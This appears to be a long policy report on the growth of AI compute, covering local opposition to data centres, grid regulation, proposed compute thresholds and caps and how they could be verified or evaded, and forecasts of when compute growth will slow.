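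Local opposition has still stopped many proposals. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's second-quarter count as 45 projects worth $68 billion. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives third-quarter figures from the firm Relae, which counted only projects that had stopped. There were 16, up from seven a year earlier, and they were worth $64 billion. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

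Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the highest count of cancellations. Heatmap and Data Center Watch both sell information about local opposition, so they have some incentive to find a lot of it.

Dollar figures are also hard to convert into computing power, because the result depends on whether they include chips. At $50 billion per gigawatt, chips included, $260 billion would pay for about 5 GW. The buildings in Anthropic's deal with Fluidstack cost about $11 billion per gigawatt without chips. At that price, $260 billion would pay for 24 GW, slightly more than all American AI data centres needed at the end of 2025.

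Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists a US pipeline of 3,146 projects, worth about $3 trillion, that are due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations Heatmap reported equal about 9% of that value, but they happened in roughly nine months, while the pipeline covers five years. At the same rate, cancellations over five years would reach $1.7 trillion, more than half of today's pipeline.

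The actual loss would be far smaller if developers kept replacing cancelled projects, as they seem to have done so far. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports rapid growth in construction despite the pauses and cancellations. Some of the cancelled projects were probably duplicate applications. Construction starts are better evidence than announcements, but they mostly reflect approvals from before the opposition became so strong.

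Developers can also avoid the grid queue by generating electricity on site, as many planned American data centres would. But gas turbines need air permits and tend to bother people who live nearby. Keeping a site below New York's 50 MW threshold is less useful to frontier developers, whose largest sites are more than 20 times that size.

### Federal efforts to speed construction

The federal government is trying to speed up data centre construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres, including those that need more than 100 MW, and to make federal land available. The Energy Department selected four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. But most data centres are on private land, where state and local governments make most decisions.

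Federal rules on grid connections could matter more. In October 2025 the Energy Department directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to consider new rules for large loads such as data centres. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The orders themselves did not change any rules. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted.

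The law firm Bracewell (2026) explains that FERC took no action in areas without a regional grid operator. Georgia is in such an area, and the main Texas grid is largely outside FERC's authority. EconoTimes lists both states as high-risk for future projects, so the federal orders do little for developers in two states where they may need help.

In October, FERC also rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

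The grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study new power stations and large customers together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators proposed rules for customers that are flexible or bring their own power supply. FERC commissioner David LaCerte had warned in June that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators didn't find them. Faster studies would help projects whose equipment is ready, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for gas turbines.

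### How widespread would limits have to be?

The effect of local limits on the world total depends on how many projects governments refuse and how many of those go elsewhere. Since 72% of AI compute goes to the United States,

world loss = 0.72 × share of American projects refused × share of those that don't move

| Refused projects that move without delay | Share of American projects governments must refuse to cut the world's additions by 10% |
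|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Half | 28% |
| Three quarters | 56% |

Even a 10% cut would delay growth by only about six weeks at the present rate, and New York alone could cause only a much smaller cut. If developers would otherwise have built a third of the 12 GW in its queue, the state would be holding back 4 GW, or 4% of the 100 GW that American AI data centres could need by 2030. Losing all 4 GW would delay the world's growth in computing by less than two weeks.

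Lowering the growth rate would take far more. To slow growth in new compute from 2.5-fold to twofold a year for three years, limits would have to cut the world's additions in the third year to (2 / 2.5)³ = 51% of what they would have been. American governments would then have to refuse about two thirds of the country's projects, even if none of the refused projects moved elsewhere.

Refusals will matter more if chips become plentiful while power remains scarce, because developers will have fewer good sites left. According to the Alabama Reflector, some leading House Democrats called in November for a national pause, which would be much harder to avoid than a state one. On present trends, American AI will need about 30 GW of additional power in 2027. Few countries could connect that much in a year, and China, which could do it most easily, can't freely buy the chips.

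## Could governments cap computing on purpose?

Permits and grid rules slow computing only as a side effect of protecting land and water and keeping electricity bills down. Governments could also limit computing deliberately. By December 2026, American lawmakers had proposed several limits on AI development, but none had become law, and few would directly restrict how many chips the world makes or runs.

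### Thresholds already in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra legal duties, while a compute cap is a legal maximum. The European Union and California have adopted thresholds but not caps.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

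California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California applies the law will affect AI rules elsewhere.

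Neither law limits growth, because a company that meets these duties may use as much compute as it likes. OpenAI used about 94 times the EU's threshold and 9 times California's to train GPT-6 Astra. Compliance is also cheap for companies this large. A compliance staff of 100 at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Both thresholds count only the compute used to build one model, so a company can run the finished model on any number of chips.

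A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. An H200 chip running at a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed would take about 7 million hours to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. At the late-2025 rental price of $4 an hour, that costs $28 million, which many start-ups can afford. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks made this objection to a bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

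### Proposals for binding limits

| Proposal | Limit | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | no AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks; a pause on advanced AI until a regulator has set rules | new cabinet-level agency | not passed |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | no figure; a regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development | Commerce Department | discussion draft |
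| SB 27 (California) | maximum share of a developer's compute for AI research, percentage not yet set | state attorney general | introduced 7 December |
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | no training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | new international body | no government has adopted it |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their proposed ban on 23 September, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. It would also cover any system that someone could easily modify to reach human-level performance, according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Courts might have to decide whether the best current models qualify. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The ban depends on what an AI system can do, so companies could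 keep buying chips to run the models it allows.

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Those inputs include computing power, so CAISI could cap it. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, limits could start around the end of 2028. By then, on current trends, the largest training runs would be about 20 times their present size. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders much sooner to stop a dangerous model. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models but wouldn't limit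 growth.

California's SB 27 would cap the share of compute that some AI developers use for research, including training and experiments (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate their own research. The bill would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and his co-authors, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so" for safety work.

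A cap on the share of compute that a developer can use for research slows research once but doesn't stop it growing afterwards. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its compute for research and the law allows 30%. Its research compute halves, but if its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it recovers in about nine months. The developer can also raise its allowance by buying more chips, so the cap could increase demand for them. California's Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits from July 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that these could include absolute limits on capability, and mentions another new Californian bill, SB 11, that would impose an outright moratorium.

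Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a far stricter plan in November 2025. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. It would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring. It would also require owners of clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in monitored facilities.

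The treaty would track chips but not cap their number, and people could keep using existing models, so the world's computing power could in principle keep growing. But investors pay for new chips partly because they expect better models, and a ban on training those models would probably cut spending on chips sharply.

Another American bill, which Congress hasn't passed, would restrict hardware more directly. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. Because 72% of AI compute goes to the United States, the world's additions could fall to 28% of their present level. At 2.5-fold annual growth, they were last at that level ln(1/0.28) / ln 2.5 = 1.4 years earlier. Companies would want to install the chips abroad, but the bill would also block exports of advanced chips to countries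 without similar protections.

### Limiting capability instead

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman prefer to limit what AI can do. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal does leave decisive details open, including the level of the first limit and who would enforce it.

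OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. If the model gives probability p to the word fragment that actually comes next, then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on private computer code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments of code.

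Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's loss figures in reply but objected to using them as a limit. Each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) also explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they could keep improving their models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

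These are strong objections to using perplexity as the only measure, but they don't rule out capability limits in general. Developers could also have outsiders test finished models. Unlike a compute cap, a capability limit still works when better algorithms get more out of the same chips. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

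A limit on capability would do little to restrict hardware. A company whose best model had reached the limit could still buy chips to serve more users, and competition would encourage it to do so.

### Why compute is easier to control than software

AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. So few companies make chips that a few governments can control the supply, for example through export licensing. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made this case in 2024 in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

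The large clusters used for frontier training runs are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Including their servers, 100,000 H100s draw about 145 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and substations of a site that size. But 16 H100s, a cluster near the MIRI treaty's limit, draw only 23 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, so power use wouldn't reveal them.

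### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would need to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are doing. Chipmakers could give every chip a serial number, and sellers could report each transfer. Inspectors would then compare those records with the chips they found in data centres.

Chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering a coded signal from a trusted computer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer, because the signal has to travel there and back. This works only if the owner can't copy the chip's secret key to a computer somewhere else.

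Checking what chips do is harder. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups to prevent large pretraining runs. If the rules allow a training run, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches to check the reported data and compute.

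Random checks can work well against large violations. If 1% of the chips in a data centre are breaking the rules, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

Several parts of this system don't exist yet. Chips would need hardware that their owners can't tamper with, and developers would want proof that inspectors couldn't steal their models. Reinforcement learning is hard to tell from ordinary use, because the model spends most of its time generating answers. Governments also lack a full record of the chips already sold, as the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China shows. If inspectors lost track of one chip in every 10,000, the missing chips would be equivalent to about 5,300 H100s at the end of 2026. At a fifth of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in five and a half days while drawing under 8 megawatts.

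Inspections may also give little warning. If a country expelled the inspectors and trained a model on 100,000 H100s, it would pass the treaty's limit in seven hours. Repeating the largest known training run would take about nine months, or one month with a million chips. Other governments would have more time to respond if the treaty also limited how many chips each country could keep.

Domestic rules could start with simpler checks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, and describes a plan to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. SB 27 would require similar reports, but Lifland and colleagues point out that independent verification wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations, so it could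 pick a method that understates its total.

### Better algorithms

A compute cap becomes less effective as developers learn to train better models with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

MIRI's cap would limit developers to about 1/940 of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. To match that model under the cap, the compute needed for a given level of performance would have to halve 9.9 times (log₂ 940). At eight months per halving, that would take 6.6 years, with a range of 4.1 to 11.5 years. The estimate relies on data up to 2023 and may be too high, because AI now does much more of the research.

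Even so, a cap would remove the larger source of growth. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, developers gain as much each year as they would from 4.5 × 2.8 = 12.6 times more compute with unchanged algorithms. Under a fixed cap, they would gain only the 2.8-fold improvement from algorithms, about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Supporters of caps reply that algorithms would improve more slowly too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. SB 27 would limit experiments as well as final training runs, and the MIRI treaty would ban research that brings superintelligence closer. A research ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since researchers can work out new methods on paper.

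Governments could also lower the cap over time, but they would have to halve it every eight months to offset the improvement Epoch AI estimates. At that rate, MIRI's limit would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about four and a half years, and 16 H100s could then reach it in 18 days. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor clusters that many universities and small companies own.

SB 27's limits have a fixed exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which creates the same problem. Lifland and colleagues warn that a newly trained model below that line may already beat the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. Companies could do their research with the smaller models, so Lifland and colleagues want lawmakers to remove or revise the exemption.

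### Splitting up the work

Developers could try to avoid a cap by spreading a training run over many small sites. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that groups of chips can train one model while exchanging 500 times less data than usual, so the sites don't need exceptionally fast connections.

A cluster of 16 H100s running at a fifth of peak speed performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. Five of these clusters could reach MIRI's limit in a year, using 80 chips that cost about $2 million. Repeating GPT-6 Astra's training in a year would take 4,700 clusters, or 75,000 chips in total, costing nearly $2 billion.

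Supporters reply that splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so a register that tracks chips from the factory would still expose a large project. Thousands of secret sites would also need many employees, any of whom could report them. These arguments are convincing for frontier training but weak for a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, especially one that uses chips sold before the register began.

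Companies could also divide the work among themselves. Under SB 27, a start-up could use a frontier developer's latest model for AI research, and the work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the developer would end up with the results. Closing this gap would mean regulating many more companies.

### Power for the regulator

Whoever sets a compute cap also decides which companies may advance. Officials could favour established developers, punish political opponents or exempt the government's own projects. A treaty that covers clusters as small as 17 H100s would also subject many laboratories and businesses that pose little danger to supervision.

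Supporters answer that a few AI companies already hold great power with little public oversight. Congress could make the regulator publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Courts can restrain a regulator but may be slow when officials have emergency powers. Mowshowitz, who supports SB 27, says he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger from AI is urgent enough to take that risk.

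### Countries outside an agreement

A country that caps its own developers gives others a chance to catch up. If the United States stopped at the level of GPT-6 Astra, China would already have enough hardware to match it. The chips Huawei makes in 2026 alone, running at a fifth of their peak speed, could perform as many operations in about a month as went into GPT-6 Astra, if Chinese engineers could make them all work together.

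In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that American limits would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal. This would probably delay them, but they could still develop better methods themselves. The United States and its allies could also tighten controls on chips and machines, although these can't take away the chips China already has.

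The United States or California could limit American companies, or require them to report to regulators, without any foreign agreement. Such limits could slow frontier training worldwide for as long as American companies stay ahead. A lasting cap on the world's computing would need both the United States, where most AI compute goes, and China, which can make its own chips. Each country would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or trust reports from devices in the chips.

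MIRI's proposed treaty would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make an international ban the official aim of US policy, but China would still have to agree to it.

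## When do forecasters expect the growth to slow?

Most detailed forecasts predict that AI compute will grow fast until at least 2027, then slow before the early 2030s. None of the forecasters below expects growth to stop. Their forecasts are hard to compare because some cover the world's stock of AI chips, while others cover one company's computing power or the size of the largest training run.

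### Four ceilings for 2030

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Epoch AI. The largest training runs had then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that pace would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 (5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶). Epoch AI asked whether power, chips, data and latency (delays inside the computation) would allow a run that large. For each, it estimated how much one developer could get by 2030 and the largest run that would support in two to nine months.

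| Constraint | Available to one developer in 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | present types of network | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

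The tightest constraint limits how large a training run can be. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI assumed that the power capacity of American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest developer might control a third of that and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. Epoch AI also expected chip output to grow 30–100% a year, depending on packaging capacity and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. In its middle case, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents, five times as many as that run would need.

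### Data and latency

Training a language model takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A common rule calls for 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens, a developer can therefore use

compute = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Epoch AI estimated that the web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. Images and video could supply about 400 trillion more. Models can also generate training data, especially in fields such as programming where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI guessed that generating data this way would roughly double the compute needed for a given model.

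The rule of 20 tokens per parameter may be far too low. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) points out that many new models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and that such models learn best from more data. If 1 in 32 parameters is active, the best ratio could be 240 tokens per active parameter. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need 2,800 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat data about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit, so 190 trillion good tokens, repeated 15 times, might be just enough.

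Latency would limit a training run even if chips were unlimited. Developers divide the training data into batches. Chips can work on a whole batch at once, but they have to update the model before they start the next one. Within each batch, the data pass through the model's layers in order, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out corrections. Therefore

training time ≥ number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

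Epoch AI calculated that a training run larger than 6 × 10³¹ FLOP couldn't finish in nine months because of the delay in processing each layer of the model. Each layer involves eight matrix multiplications, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Starting one on an A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results from the eight chips in a server takes another 9.2, so the delay is at least 8 × 13.7 = 110 microseconds per layer. Epoch AI used 120 in its calculation. A run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP would train a model with 700 trillion parameters on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, or 230 million batches of 60 million tokens. To finish in nine months, the chips would have to complete a batch every tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 840 layers.

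Chips in different servers take longer to exchange results, and a delay of 400 microseconds per layer lowers the ceiling on a training run to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches raise the ceiling, but only until the extra data stop improving each update. If the largest runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would reach Epoch AI's range for the latency limit between 2032 and 2034. Data and latency limit individual training runs, so a company that reached either limit could still buy more chips to run experiments or serve its users.

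### How the study had held up by late 2026

Training compute is close to the path Epoch AI described. Growth of fourfold a year for two years from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 8 × 10²⁶, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra used. The growth was uneven, though. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), with very wide uncertainty, was that no company had yet made a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The largest runs now have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

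Epoch AI was too pessimistic about power. It expected American AI data centres to have 30 GW in 2030, but they passed that level in 2026 if the United States has 72% of the world's roughly 46 GW. It also seems, so far, to have put the constraints in the wrong order, since chips and memory held back growth in 2026 more than electricity did. It correctly predicted that packaging and memory would limit chip production.

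Another assumption was that training runs would get longer, which lets developers use more compute without buying more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs had been lengthening 1.4-fold a year and could last a year by about 2029 (range 2026 to 2036). Few developers would want to go beyond that, because better chips and methods would appear before the run ended. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 4.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year (4.5 / 1.4) unless developers added hardware faster.

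### A forecast of growth until 2030

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion a year later in *AI in 2030* (2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It forecasts training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI found no technical obstacle that would clearly prevent this. It considered investment the main uncertainty, although companies' spending plans already supported the trend until 2028. It also found tentative evidence that frontier runs had settled at about two months, so longer runs may no longer be adding to growth.

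Forecasters expected the world's installed compute to grow only 2.3-fold a year. Training runs could grow faster because each used just 2.5% of the world's capacity. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 20 million H100-equivalents, which would be 4% of the world's stock in 2030 if analysts' spending forecasts are right, and 6% if spending stays flat after 2026. Such a run therefore looks feasible even if growth in the world's compute slows sharply, provided one company is willing to pay for it.

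The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also judges that power and chips probably won't stop the largest runs from growing before 2030, but that nobody knows whether investment will last. It cites a survey in which the median expert expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030, which is about 35 GW on average. If American AI data centres draw 70% of their capacity and their demand keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, they will use more than that in 2027, so the median forecast implies that growth will slow markedly.

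### Longer waits between investments

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth would slow soon, because each increase in scale takes longer to prepare than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. An investment of $300 billion might require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting.

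Waiting matters because investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold increase at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what the resulting AI earns before deciding on the next. Edelman and Ho found that the value of OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Waiting an extra year for each tenfold increase slows growth to 1.8-fold a year, and waiting two extra years slows it to 1.6-fold. They estimate that longer waits would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

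This argument depends on investors being more patient than they have been. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's lenders agreed to finance chips before the company had the revenue to pay for them. But investors' impatience doesn't make factories open sooner, and suppliers were sold out in 2026, which fits this part of the argument well.

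### When budgets stop rising

Nesov expects a much sharper slowdown because of rising costs. He compares the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. The computing speed of the largest training system rose about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Its cost rose about 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

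Nesov thinks companies might just be able to afford the first sum, but not the second unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, only price-performance improves, at about 1.4-fold a year. The largest systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and at the slower pace another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov's figure for 2028 still looks reasonable. Microsoft's Fairwater site should reach 2.26 GW that year, which would cost $113 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt. A $770 billion system would use nearly two thirds of what analysts expect all five hyperscalers to spend in 2030. Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning on checkable problems would give models broad new abilities. AI now solves open mathematical problems, so that doubt looks weaker and his exception for commercial success is more likely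 to apply.

A reader replied that growth would slow only to about 1.56-fold a year, because each year factories would make 1.3 times as many chips and each chip would be 1.2 times better. Part of the difference between the two forecasts comes from chipmakers' profits, which would shrink if demand levelled off. Nesov answered that removing those profits could cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, a one-time gain worth less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

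### AI 2027 and the limit on wafers

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the best test so far of a forecast of the world total. Romeo Dean wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It predicted 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. The 2026 estimates below come from earlier sections and are partly projections.

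| End of 2026 | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, in H100-equivalents | 40 million | 53 million |
| AI investment during the year | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power capacity | 29 GW | about 46 GW |

Growth has been faster and more expensive than Dean expected. He put the full cost of an H100-equivalent at $20,000 in 2026, but $1 trillion for 33 million of them is about $30,000 each. Rising memory prices probably explain part of the gap. The AI Futures Project graded its own compute forecasts as mostly on pace, except the one for the largest training run.

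Dean expected wafer supply to start limiting chip output after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65-fold to 1.25-fold a year. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, growth in new compute would fall from 2.2-fold to 1.7-fold a year. He thought AI chips would use at most about 40% of TSMC's advanced capacity by 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects them to take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output that year, so the slowdown could come on Dean's schedule even though TSMC is expanding.

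Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, names EUV machines as the main limit. It forecasts about 370 GW of AI compute in 2031, with annual growth falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. The world would have about 700 EUV machines by then, and half of their capacity could produce chips for 390–430 GW. That count now looks low, because ASML's plans and the increase it is considering for 2028 would bring the total to about 560 by the end of that year and past 700 in 2030, even if ASML expanded no further.

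### The forecasts on one scale

The growth rates below are for computing power. Edelman and Ho's rates combine growth in spending with a 30% annual gain in price-performance. The last figure from Europe 2031 combines growth in electrical power with a 40% annual gain in efficiency.

| Forecast | What it covers | Expected limit | When growth slows | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
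| Epoch AI, 2024 | largest training run | power, then chips | not before 2030 | 4× | not given |
| *AI in 2030* | largest training run | investment | probably not before 2030 | 4–5× | not given |
| Edelman and Ho | one developer's compute | lead times | gradually from 2025 | 2.9× | about 2× on average to 2035 |
| Nesov | largest training system | money | about 2029 | 3.55× | 1.4× |
| Dean | world's new compute | wafers | after 2027 | 2.2× | 1.7× |
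| Europe 2031 | world's AI compute | EUV machines | gradually to 2031 | 2.2× (in power) | about 1.75× |

The slower rates range from 1.4-fold to twofold a year, so computing power would still double every one to two years. The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence because some of them share sources. Dean and Nesov both rely on Epoch AI's hardware trends, and Europe 2031 builds on the AI Futures Project's work. The forecasters who start from chips also assume companies will get enough electricity. Europe 2031's 370 GW is more than three times the average power that the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

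Predictions of an earlier slowdown have done badly. In August 2025 the research firm Omdia said growth was likely peaking and forecast that sales of AI data-centre chips would rise from $207 billion that year to $286 billion in 2030, which is growth of less than 7% a year. The United States alone imported $143 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026, although that total includes complete servers.

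### The shape of an ending

The simplest model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the amount of compute at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time when N reaches half of K. N grows at the rate r × (1 − N/K). When N is far below K, the term in brackets is almost 1, so growth is nearly exponential. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year at first, growth slows to 2.48-fold a year when compute reaches 1% of the ceiling, 2.28-fold at 10% and 1.6-fold at 50%.

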